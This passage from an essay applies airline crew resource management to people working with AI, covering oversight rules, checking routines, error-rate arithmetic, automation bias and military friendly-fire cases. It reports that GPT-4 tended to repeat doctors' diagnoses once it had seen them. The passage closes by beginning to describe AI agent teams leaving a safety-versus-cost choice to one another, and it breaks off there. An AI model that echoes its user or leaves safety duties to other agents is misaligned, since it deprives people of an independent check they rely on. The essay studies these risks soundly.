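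Article 26 requires authority as well as training, so if the hospital's drafting system counted as high-risk, the pharmacist would also need the power to hold up a discharge. But the article doesn't set out what the training should contain, and an organisation could comply without measuring whether the training had improved anyone's decisions.

European regulators have put more emphasis on automation and monitoring in the compulsory CRM courses for aviation. The EU AI Act affects aviation indirectly, because the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules.

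Those rules are not yet final. In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) described its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, to Asian and Pacific regulators as a proposal. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the human to have a workable role, with training and the means to override the system and recover from its failures. That principle is sound, but there is no rule yet on how many hours an airline's pilots must practise with a faulty AI.

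The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) belonged to the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. It had been less active in the US, at least by 2023, when Miller and Holley complained that it had not promoted training for the kind of automation failure that worried them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A first officer who makes a serious mistake may lose their licence, and is on board if the aircraft crashes. An AI system has nothing comparable at stake. Ziakkas and colleagues note that responsibility stays with the human operators and their organisations, whatever the system recommended. The Alabama judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* likewise reprimanded the lawyers for ChatGPT's false citations. Two human pilots both answer for a check they share, but a person working with an AI answers for it alone, even if they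 could not inspect how the system reached its advice.

Ziakkas and colleagues fear that some pilots will find this stressful and that others will stop feeling responsible. They also worry about "just culture", the practice of not punishing honest mistakes so that people will report them. If managers regard the system as the authority, a pilot who wrongly overrules it may expect worse treatment than one who follows it with the same result. Pilots would then have a reason to accept bad advice, and assertiveness training will not remove that reason.

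AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes. Pilots can often guess how a colleague will go wrong, because they have misheard an altitude or rushed a checklist themselves. It is harder for them to predict that an AI will invent a court case and cite it in the correct format. Pilots usually notice when conventional automation surprises them, as Ziakkas and colleagues point out, whereas confusion about an AI's advice may persist until little margin of safety is left. Crews will therefore depend more on independent checks.

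A further difficulty is that an AI system can change overnight. Shively and colleagues note that airline pilots who have never met can fly together safely because they have trained on the same standard procedures and know what to expect. An update could change an AI system's behaviour for every crew in the fleet at once, even though its name and screen stay the same. The National Academies therefore expect that organisations will have to keep reassessing their training. Airlines already retrain pilots when aircraft equipment changes, so the problem is manageable in principle, but an annual course can't keep up with monthly updates.

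The hardest case is a system that is better at the task than the person supervising it. Under CRM, the captain must be able to judge when another crew member is right, even if that person is the better pilot.

Suppose a system picks the best airport for a diversion 98 times out of 100, and a pilot working alone does so 90 times. A pilot who considers the system's recommendation but always follows their own judgement still gets 90 right, while accepting every recommendation would get 98. To do better than 98, the pilot has to catch at least one of the system's two errors and almost never overrule it when it is right. That is feasible if the pilot has information the system lacks, such as that a nearby hospital has closed its emergency department.

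A course's emphasis should therefore depend on how good the system is. Pilots mostly need to learn to challenge a weak system, but with a strong one they may need to learn to listen, which was the lesson CRM's founders had for captains. The gap between the pilots' abilities and the system's may also widen over time. Participants in an EASA survey were concerned that human knowledge and abilities would degrade if AI took over tasks even partially.

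### Teammate or tool

These differences make a good case for calling AI a tool. The user of a tool is plainly responsible for the result, nobody expects a tool to notice that its user has misunderstood, and the obvious step is to test it before relying on it. EASA reasons this way about AI-based tools in aviation organisations. If staff independently verify everything a tool produces, it may need no formal qualification. If they rely on its output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under this approach, the tool itself must be shown to be fit for the work, and the user's good teamwork doesn't count as evidence of that.

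Calling AI a teammate may also raise expectations too far. In research described by the National Academies, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that people often wanted an AI teammate to be at least as good as a human one. The National Academies committee considered this unrealistic, partly because the systems of the time couldn't do much of what teamwork involves. The word "teammate" can also make replacing a person sound natural. According to *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* in Communications of the ACM, computer scientists and human factors experts have warned against replacing one of the two pilots with an AI.

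Supporters of the teammate view can reply that "tool" describes some of these systems badly because, unlike a torque wrench, they offer unprompted advice and monitor their users for signs of fatigue. Someone who thinks of an AI as a tool may never think to tell it what they know or ask which options it rejected. This loss of information was Shively and colleagues' original concern.

Under EASA's classification, each side seems to be right about different systems. At Level 1, AI helps a person gather information or decide, and "tool" fits reasonably well. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, so the person needs to know what it is going to do and when to step in, much as they would with a colleague. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention, and EASA says the human user of some applications could be far away or absent. CRM would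 then have no crew to train in the usual sense, though it might still help the people who maintain the system or deal with its failures.

Most of the useful habits don't depend on calling the AI a crew member. A pilot can announce a change of route, have the system check it and watch what the aircraft does without believing that the system is a colleague. Thinking of the AI as a teammate seems sound advice for engineers, because it leads them to build systems that share information and accept it from the pilot. It is riskier advice for pilots, who may take it as permission to check less.

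Experiments are needed to measure how large that risk is, and the proposals so far rest on argument. Researchers could train two groups of pilots on the same system, telling one group that it is a teammate and the other that it is a tool, and then compare how closely each group's reliance on the system matched its reliability.

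## Checking what the AI says

Airline crews check each other's actions with a routine called verbalize, verify, monitor. One person states an intended action, another confirms it, and both watch the result. This routine should carry over to AI better than assertiveness training does, but only if the checker can find out whether the other is right.

### From two pilots to a pilot and an AI

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to descend to 10,000 feet. Before touching the autopilot, the pilot flying says, "I'm going to set ten thousand and start the descent." The other pilot, who also heard the controller, checks the number against the clearance and answers, "Ten thousand, agreed." The pilot flying then changes the mode, and both watch the display and the altimeter to check that the aircraft descends and levels off at 10,000 feet.

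If the pilot flying misheard the altitude, the colleague should notice at the second step. If the pilot said 10,000 but dialled 11,000, the mistake will show only at the third step. Shively and colleagues add that the opening statement can be a question, such as "Is the next turn to the right?", and that a busy colleague can confirm without speaking. Crews also use the routine on the ground, where a pilot taxiing at an unfamiliar airport calls out each turn well before reaching it.

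Here is how the same steps might look when an AI recommends an airport for a diversion.

| Step | Two pilots change an autopilot mode | A pilot checks an AI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalize | The pilot flying states the new altitude. | The system names an airport and lists the data it used. |
| Verify | The other pilot compares it with the clearance they heard. | The pilot reads the original weather report and the fuel gauges. |
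| Monitor | Both watch the altimeter. | The pilot notes how much fuel should remain at a point on the route, and checks it there. |

Monitoring is often the weakest step in work with AI because some errors take a long time to show. A pilot can see a wrong altitude on the altimeter within minutes, but a patient sent home without a blood thinner may seem well for weeks. When results come that late, verifying the AI's output before acting on it has to provide almost all the protection.

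The person can also state a plan and have the AI check it, but the AI may simply agree. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them, and 3 per cent of the time when it answered first. The doctor's answer sometimes influenced the model even when it was told to ignore that answer. An AI that checks a person's plan should therefore produce its own assessment before it receives the plan.

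### When the verifier sees only the AI's account

The second pilot in the cockpit heard the clearance directly, but someone who reads only an AI's summary of a document has no original to check it against. They may notice that the summary contradicts itself, but not that the system left out or made up a fact. If the system misread the weather report, its recommendation and explanation may agree with each other because both rest on the same misreading.

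People find that sort of agreement persuasive. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether these two assessments agreed or not, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct. Participants who saw the separate assessments still accepted more of the correct advice (75 per cent instead of 70) and overruled less of the wrong advice (36 per cent instead of 42). The change came from the cases where the assessments agreed. Seeing them disagree, which ought to have been a warning, did not change participants' decisions. Written explanations also led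 people to accept more advice without helping them find errors.

Omissions are even harder to catch, as *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) found in a simulator study with 32 professional pilots. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, where many other Hamburg-bound flights would also be heading. The system did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what its table showed. One group of eight pilots received AI help only as a set of recommendations after the closure. Six of them chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight pilots who had the same table without AI help. The difference was statistically significant, though the groups were small and the "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula. The other two pilots in the recommendations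 group considered traffic, and both had ignored the system's list and started from their own options. In another group of eight, which had also received hints about nearby airports throughout the flight, three chose Hanover without considering traffic and five ruled it out because of traffic.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on reviewing nuclear safety documents, recommends linking every AI finding to the regulation, source document or factual claim behind it. A reviewer who follows the link can then catch an invented citation or a misread table. This wouldn't have helped at Hanover, because there is no link to a fact the system didn't take into account. To catch omissions, reviewers need their own idea of what the answer should cover.

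### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker can miss an AI's error, or overrule an answer that was correct. Suppose the AI errs at rate e, the checker catches a share d of its errors, and the checker wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers. The final error rate is then

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the AI's errors that the checker misses, and the second counts the correct answers that the checker makes wrong. The formula assumes that a checker who catches an error replaces it with the right answer. The figures below are illustrative and are for 1,000 cases, with the AI wrong in 5 per cent of them.

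| | No checker | Checker A (d = 60%, f = 2%) | Checker B (d = 80%, f = 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Correct answers overruled | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| Final errors | 50 | 39 | 48 |

Checker B catches more of the AI's errors than checker A but is barely better than no checker. With 950 correct answers and only 50 wrong ones, a small rise in f adds more errors than a large rise in d removes. Checking reduces errors only if d divided by f is greater than (1 − e) divided by e, which is 19 here. The ratio of d to f is 30 for checker A and 20 for checker B.

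The ratio needed for a check to reduce errors rises as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate fell to 1 per cent, the ratio would have to exceed 99, and checker A would turn 10 errors into about 24. A software update that made the AI more accurate could therefore make a useful check harmful, even if the checker worked exactly as before.

Two facts qualify this conclusion. Some errors do more harm than others, so a hospital might gladly accept several needless changes to avoid one missed blood thinner. Checkers also don't have to replace the answer themselves. If an objection leads to a call to the doctor, a mistaken one wastes a few minutes, but the correct answer usually stands.

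The car-price experiment supplies values for the formula. Across all its conditions, participants overruled about 39 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 28 per cent of its right ones. With an AI that erred in 25 per cent of cases, this produced a final error rate of about 36 per cent, so participants would have made fewer errors by accepting every answer. They were ordinary buyers, since Mishra and colleagues had excluded car dealers, and professionals might be better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. But *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) found a milder version of this problem among clinicians making decisions about melanoma. With AI support, they scored about 8 percentage points higher than without it and about 2 points lower than the AI alone, although chance could explain the 2-point gap.

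Human reviewers can sometimes improve considerably on what the AI does alone. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and people and AI together did better than either alone on most of the legal requirements they checked. Reviewers can presumably check each requirement against the court papers, whereas a used-car buyer has no similar way to check the right price. This may explain much of the difference between the two results.

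### Why checking weakens when the system is usually right

The share of errors a person catches changes with experience. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which people check an aid less after repeatedly finding it correct. An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time may therefore be most harmful after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. If a system errs in 5 per cent of cases, somebody who reviews 20 cases a day will meet one error a day, on average. If it errs in 0.5 per cent, they will meet one every ten working days, and on the other nine days a careless check will give the same result as a careful one.

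People also come to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Once the system has suggested a problem, reviewers may look less widely for others. In one set of simulator studies that Stein cites, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they would not.

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a US Naval Postgraduate School report, say that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. They attribute this to dependence on the automation, confusion about what mode it is in, fatigue from alarms and long monitoring, and skills that decay without practice. They consider these problems manageable, but only by people who know how each one shows up in the specific system they supervise.

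People can fail to check an AI's work even when they have plenty of time. A nuclear safety review can last months, so reviewers don't face the pressure that pilots do in an emergency, but they have longer to form bad habits. Several people also work on each review, and each may assume that another has checked the AI's work.

A manager can't detect this decline from acceptance rates alone. If reviewers change fewer of the AI's findings, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Stein suggests occasionally inserting deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, which measures d directly. To measure f as well, the test would need some correct answers that look odd.

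### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy is for people to form a judgement before they see the AI's. Zhang and colleagues interviewed a pilot, apparently a captain, who compared this with CRM. In the pilot's view, if a captain names a favourite airport, the first officer will probably agree ("No, let's do it"), so it's better to keep the question open: "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy."

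Experiments on the order of advice give this some support. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. When the summaries came afterwards, people often didn't revise their opinion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which the model had low confidence, where a human check should be most valuable. People who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

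The most direct test among doctors suggests the opposite. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors either to see the AI's opinion first or to commit to a diagnosis before seeing it. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they saw it second, compared with 75 per cent without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

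I would not read that as a refutation.

The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, and anchoring on a system that good does little harm. The trial was also too small to detect differences under about 10 points. When the AI was given the doctor's answer first, it often repeated it, so doctors who went first didn't always get an independent second opinion.

A drawback of judging first is that people tend to stick with their decision. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. People kept a correct answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched from a wrong answer only 34 per cent of the time when the AI was right. Judging first may therefore raise d and f together, as with checker B. It can still be worthwhile. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with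 Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and all five improved on balance, although the AI misled them in some cases.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that clinicians record their own judgement first in every case. Stein would require this only for findings that matter to safety, which seems better given the mixed evidence and the extra work. It may also be worth doing for a random sample of routine cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person and an AI give the same answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. A recorded first judgement shows where the two differed and whose answer was adopted.

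### Adding a second checker

In the illustrative example, checker A missed 20 of the AI's 50 errors. A second checker who also catches 60 per cent of errors, independently of A, would leave 8. One who misses 80 per cent of the errors A missed would leave 16. Both second checkers could catch 30 of the 50 errors overall, so an employer couldn't tell them apart by testing each person alone.

A second checker with the power to overrule would also turn about 19 more correct answers into errors if f is again 2 per cent. The total would then be 46 errors with the independent checker and 54 with the other, both worse than the 39 with checker A alone. A disagreement should lead to a closer look at the case, and neither checker should win automatically.

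Errors are independent less often than one might expect, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. They propose that hospitals, before adopting an AI, compare its answers with doctors' unaided answers on the same patients. In their invented example, doctors err in 9.5 per cent of cases and the AI in 7.5 per cent. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, but the hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5 per cent. The idea is good, but the audit needs a lot of data. By their calculation, doctors and an AI whose errors were independent would pass the proposed test in only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 per cent of audits with 20,000.

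Berger and colleagues tested a cheaper arrangement by recombining the recorded decisions. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice, because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. When the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate, since the second person sided with the AI slightly more than half the time. An organisation mainly worried about AI errors might reasonably prefer another method.

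### What checking costs in time

Berger and colleagues' method needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. That difference was not statistically significant, but when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and became significant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies of whether such AI help saves clinicians time. They found no overall difference, but their estimate was consistent with anything from a saving of four minutes to a loss of five.

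Suppose each check takes three minutes, so a thousand checks take 50 hours. In that time, checker A prevents a net 11 errors, or one for about every four and a half hours of checking, while checker B prevents a net two, or one for every 25 hours. Spending four and a half hours to prevent one error might be worthwhile in a hospital but not in a marketing department.

People can do some of the thinking before time runs short. Some of Zhang and colleagues' pilots used a version of the system that flagged possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. When a passenger had a heart attack, those who also received recommendations at that point decided 82 seconds faster, on average, than pilots who first saw recommendations in the emergency. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, but it has a plausible explanation. Many of the faster pilots had already chosen an airport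 in case something urgent happened, and only needed to check whether the system recommended the same one.

### When the person cannot judge the output

A checker who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will overrule both at the same rate. If that rate is 10 per cent, the illustrative AI's 50 errors become 140, because the checker removes five errors but adds 95 by overruling correct answers. Accepting every answer would leave fewer errors, but the check would then be a formality.

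Something similar happened in one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own, they were right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. Asking a second person to settle disagreements helped little, and people would have done better by taking more of the AI's advice.

Someone who can't judge an AI's answer as a whole may still be able to check part of it. A lawyer who can't assess an argument about patent chemistry can find out whether the cited cases exist, and a nurse who can't assess a diagnosis can confirm that the system had the right patient's test results. Stein recommends that organisations hold regular reviews without AI so that staff keep the skill they need to notice its failures.

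If nobody available can judge the answer, the organisation has to test the system beforehand on cases with known answers and use the results to decide whether it can run without a human check. If no such cases exist either, adding an approver gives the organisation someone to blame but does not protect it from errors. Limiting the system to decisions that people can reverse after seeing the results would be safer.

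## Dividing the work and speaking up

Checking an AI's output helps only if someone is assigned to do it and others act on what that person finds. Airlines assign checking through standard procedures and briefings, and they teach crew members to be assertive so that their concerns are heard. These methods need some changes when a crew works with an AI.

### How strangers become a crew

Standard procedures, such as checklists and callouts, let pilots who have just met fly together, and a missing callout is itself a warning. Shively and colleagues describe CRM as another set of standard procedures, for working with people instead of equipment. It gives pilots a fair idea of how an unfamiliar colleague will treat them, for instance when they point out a mistake.

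Procedures are the same for every flight, so crews use a briefing to cover what is different about each one. The captain might mention a storm near the destination and a first officer who is new to the aircraft, and settle who will do what if the approach goes badly. The briefing also gives the first officer a sense of how the captain works. A captain who asks for questions and waits for them will probably hear more from the first officer later than one who reads out the list and moves on. Good crews brief again in flight when the plan changes, and once more after landing to review what went well or badly.

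### A working agreement, line by line

A working agreement serves roughly the same purpose for automation as standard procedures do for people. An organisation writes it in advance, when there is time to think, so that the crew can put it into effect in seconds. The invented example below covers the hospital system that drafts medicine lists for patients going home.

| Question | What the agreement lays down |
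|---|---|
| Who acts? | The AI drafts the list. A named pharmacist compares it with the earlier prescriptions and the ward's records, then signs. The AI cannot release a list. |
| When must the AI alert? | It alerts when a regular medicine is missing, or a dose has changed, and the records give no reason. For blood thinners and insulin, it alerts at any change. |
| Who may override? | The pharmacist may correct the draft or dismiss an alert, and writes down why. Dismissing an alert about a blood thinner or insulin also takes a doctor's agreement. |
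| What if nobody answers? | The list stays unsigned. After 20 minutes the system pages the senior pharmacist. |
| What happens under high workload? | With more than six drafts waiting, the pharmacist presses a button. The AI holds back minor queries, such as those about vitamins, and a second pharmacist takes half the queue. The comparison with the records stays compulsory. |

The alert threshold matters because hospitals routinely change medicines on purpose. Suppose a pharmacist handles 30 patients a day, each with four changes. An AI that flagged every change would raise 120 alerts, and the pharmacist would soon stop reading them. If doctors had recorded reasons for 110 of the changes, the threshold in the table would leave ten alerts, plus any for blood thinners and insulin. Shively and colleagues suggest a similar limit for aircraft, so that the automation doesn't propose a new route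 whenever the wind shifts slightly.

They also explain why a person, rather than the automation, might press the button. Automation could try to detect that someone is overloaded and take over some of the work, but it would then have to announce the change to a person who is already too busy. A pharmacist who makes the change knows when it happened. If a pharmacist presses the button every afternoon, that also shows the hospital that it needs more staff.

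This agreement has a weakness that better wording can't fix. An AI that overlooked apixaban in the old prescriptions when it wrote the draft may overlook it again when it looks for missing medicines. A separate, simpler program should therefore generate the alerts, and the pharmacist still has to compare the lists.

### A copilot with CRM rules in its code

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) programmed two CRM rules into a software copilot for an air taxi, a small aircraft that would carry passengers short distances over a city. The copilot waits for the pilot to acknowledge what it has reported, and the pilot has the final say in every decision.

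In the first scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The aircraft can also find its position with a laser scanner and a unit that tracks the aircraft's movement. The copilot treats a sensor as reliable if the position it gives roughly matches that of at least one other sensor. When GPS matches neither, the copilot warns the pilot that GPS is unreliable and changes sensors only if the pilot agrees. In the second scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and abandons the landing. The copilot repeats the GPS warning, then proposes another place to land and gives its reasons. The pilot can accept the proposal or ask for alternatives.

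The researchers used mathematical software to prove that their model of the team would follow certain rules. One rule was that the sensor in use must not change if the pilot disagrees with the warning. If the pilot wrongly trusts the GPS, the aircraft therefore stays on a bad sensor even though the software is working as intended. The proof also depends on the pilot responding to every warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left for later work the case of a pilot who is too busy to respond, although that is when a crew most needs the agreement. For this reason, the hospital's agreement includes a line about unanswered alerts.

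Building the model exposed faults. Of the nine errors the researchers list, two were gaps in the code that should have handled the pilot's replies. In another, the copilot could recommend a sensor without checking that it was reliable. Most organisations won't write mathematical proofs about their working agreements, but they can look for the same faults by asking, for each line, what happens if the person says no or doesn't reply.

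### Getting to know an automated teammate

A crew can follow an agreement better if its members know how the automation tends to behave. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared ways of teaching this. They recruited 60 people at a university, nearly all experienced video game players, for a surveillance game. Each participant flew one aircraft and an AI flew another. The pair earned points for identifying targets from a distance, and for identifying the targets' weapons, which meant flying close enough to be hit. The AI's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to give the AI the dangerous work.

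The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document on the AI's strengths and weaknesses and how it chose its targets. Another played a practice round with the AI. The control group learned only that the AI would help with the search and how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

The average scores were nearly the same: 1,287 for the group that read the document, 1,295 for the group that practised and 1,275 for the control group. But preparation changed how people divided the work. Both prepared groups were more likely to send the AI to identify weapons, especially in the first two rounds, and the control group began to do so later. So preparation mostly saved people the time of working out the strategy themselves.

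Each method had a drawback. Participants who had read the document tended to leave all the dangerous work to the AI. This earned a safe score of about 1,300 but ruled out the bonus for finishing early, because the AI couldn't identify every weapon in time alone. Participants who had practised were more willing to let the AI set its own priorities, but they reported more effort and frustration. On a three-question quiz about what the AI would do next, both prepared groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the control group 1.5, a difference that chance could explain. Previous experience with AI didn't clearly help either, and in the prepared groups, people who had it scored lower on the quiz than people who didn't, perhaps because they expected this AI to work like others they knew.

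Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation. That seems sensible, though they didn't test the combination. Their interviews are useful for deciding what the document should cover. Participants valued knowing how the AI made decisions and what it did better or worse than they did, but most found its exact formulas too complicated to use during play. The experiment can't show whether preparation helps people notice bad advice, because the AI followed fixed rules and gave no bad advice.

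### Speaking up to a captain

An authority gradient is the difference in status that makes junior members reluctant to challenge senior ones. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues, 1998) attributes it to a general social process, in which status shapes who has influence in a group, rather than to domineering captains or timid first officers. The same thing happens between officers and enlisted personnel. If this explanation is right, an airline can't solve the problem by hiring bolder first officers, and teaching juniors to be assertive solves only part of it.

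Graded assertiveness gives a junior member a series of steps, each harder to ignore than the one before. At 17:49, United 173 had 5,000 pounds of fuel and was burning about 220 pounds a minute. The flight engineer could have started with a question, such as "How much longer do you want to hold?" If that failed, he could have stated the problem by saying "We have less than 23 minutes of fuel." Then he could have said what he wanted, such as "Captain, we need to start the approach now." As a last resort, the first officer could have told the controller that they were short of fuel and turned towards the airport. Someone who has practised these steps doesn't have to work out under stress how blunt to be, and a captain who knows them can tell from the wording how serious the problem is.

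Threat and error management depends on people speaking up, as an article from the Flight Safety Foundation points out. Pilots don't always do so, even though their industry has taught CRM for four decades. In *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) surveyed 822 airline pilots and found that most had, as first officers, hesitated to share a safety concern or felt silenced after sharing one. Two-thirds said they had hesitated between one and ten times a year. AIN's *ACSF Forum Highlights Good Work Culture* (2022) reports that 93 per cent of the first officers surveyed sometimes or always felt compelled to adapt to the captain's style. These are pilots' own recollections, and those with bad experiences may have been keener to respond. We also can't tell from the survey how often the silence mattered.

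Recordings from accidents suggest that silence is only part of the problem. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examined cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that somebody on the flight deck had raised a safety concern in all but two. On Kalitta 808, for example, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was too slow while the others were busy looking for a light near the runway. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

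The two findings are compatible. A first officer may keep quiet about several small worries a year and still speak up when a crash seems close. Noort and colleagues also counted concerns that captains raised. Their sample shows that speaking up is often not enough to prevent an accident. It can't show that speaking up is useless, because it contains only accidents and leaves out every flight on which a warning prevented one.

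Crew members raised fewer concerns when others had ignored or dismissed earlier ones. Poor listening was also associated with greater damage to the aircraft, although it explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in damage. After the first CRM courses, around 1981, crews raised fewer concerns and seemed to listen better, mainly in countries where people are less accepting of differences in power. Perhaps first officers don't need to repeat a warning when the captain listens the first time. But the paper's figures for the overall improvement in listening are inconsistent, since the test result it prints would not be statistically significant. The same is true of its finding that crews listened less to junior members, so both results need checking.

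Later work supports the emphasis on listening. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) examined 45 transcripts from before crashes and near misses. It concluded that crews build an accurate shared picture of a danger when members engage with a concern, for instance by discussing it. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis covering 412 incidents, found that listening helped teams regain their grasp of the situation and made the incidents less severe. A course that trains first officers to speak up therefore needs to spend at least as much time training captains to respond.

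### When the junior member is a machine

An AI has no career to protect, so it can state the fuel remaining in minutes instead of hinting. Getting people to listen is harder. A first officer can touch the captain's shoulder or change tone, and Shively and colleagues ask what the equivalent would be for automation. One possibility is a graded alert. The system could show a note on the screen, then speak a sentence with the relevant number and the action needed, and finally contact another person. The working agreement would set the threshold for each step. The later steps have to be rare, or people will learn to ignore them too.

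An AI can also defer too readily. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 was far more likely to list all of a doctor's diagnoses if it had seen them first. A captain with such an assistant would hear their own opinion repeated and might mistake it for an independent one. A first officer who already had doubts might be even less willing to voice them, because the captain and the computer would seem to agree.

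The air taxi example suggests a way to keep human authority without this problem. When the pilot rejects the GPS warning, the copilot leaves the sensor in use but can still report that the sensor is unreliable, and it does so again when the pilot has to choose a new landing site. Good first officers do much the same when they carry out a decision while making clear that they disagree. A working agreement can let people overrule the AI's proposed actions without letting them change what it reports.

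### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy have given people different roles in two similar air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Depending on its mode, each can identify aircraft, pick out threats and fire missiles with or without a person's approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services have used the systems.

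Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to respond. Critics said that the training consisted of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice fired on coalition aircraft they had mistaken for threats, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required an operator to approve the shot, and the operator approved it even though the identification was wrong. Operators formally had the final say, but they had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

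The Navy put more weight on human judgement. Several qualified sailors work to identify a contact, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty.

Human judgement failed in 1988 when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, while fighting Iranian vessels. Nearly 300 people died. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Under extreme stress, they seem to have missed the system's answer rather than weighed and rejected it.

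We can't tell from these cases which service had the better approach, because they are a handful of disasters fifteen years apart and the Navy manual dates from after the Vincennes incident. But they do call for different remedies. The Patriot operators needed practice with false identifications, so that they would actually decide whether to approve a shot. On the Vincennes, it might have helped to assign one sailor to read the aircraft's altitude from the display twice and say aloud whether it was rising.

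A more recent error on an Aegis ship involved both a poor briefing and a failure to speak up. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The system that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre and didn't know about the fault. The returning fighters appeared on the new shift's screens as unknown contacts, although other data should have shown they were friendly.

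U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for pressing a concern until somebody acts on it. The investigation, as quoted by Task & Purpose, found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent USS Gettysburg from shooting down a Navy F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that people on the ship ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The captain had lost situational awareness, and his team couldn't help him regain it. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of the group, so its crew had had little time to get used to working with the other ships.

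### When AI agents leave safety to one another

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found it in teams made up entirely of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases in the test group would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

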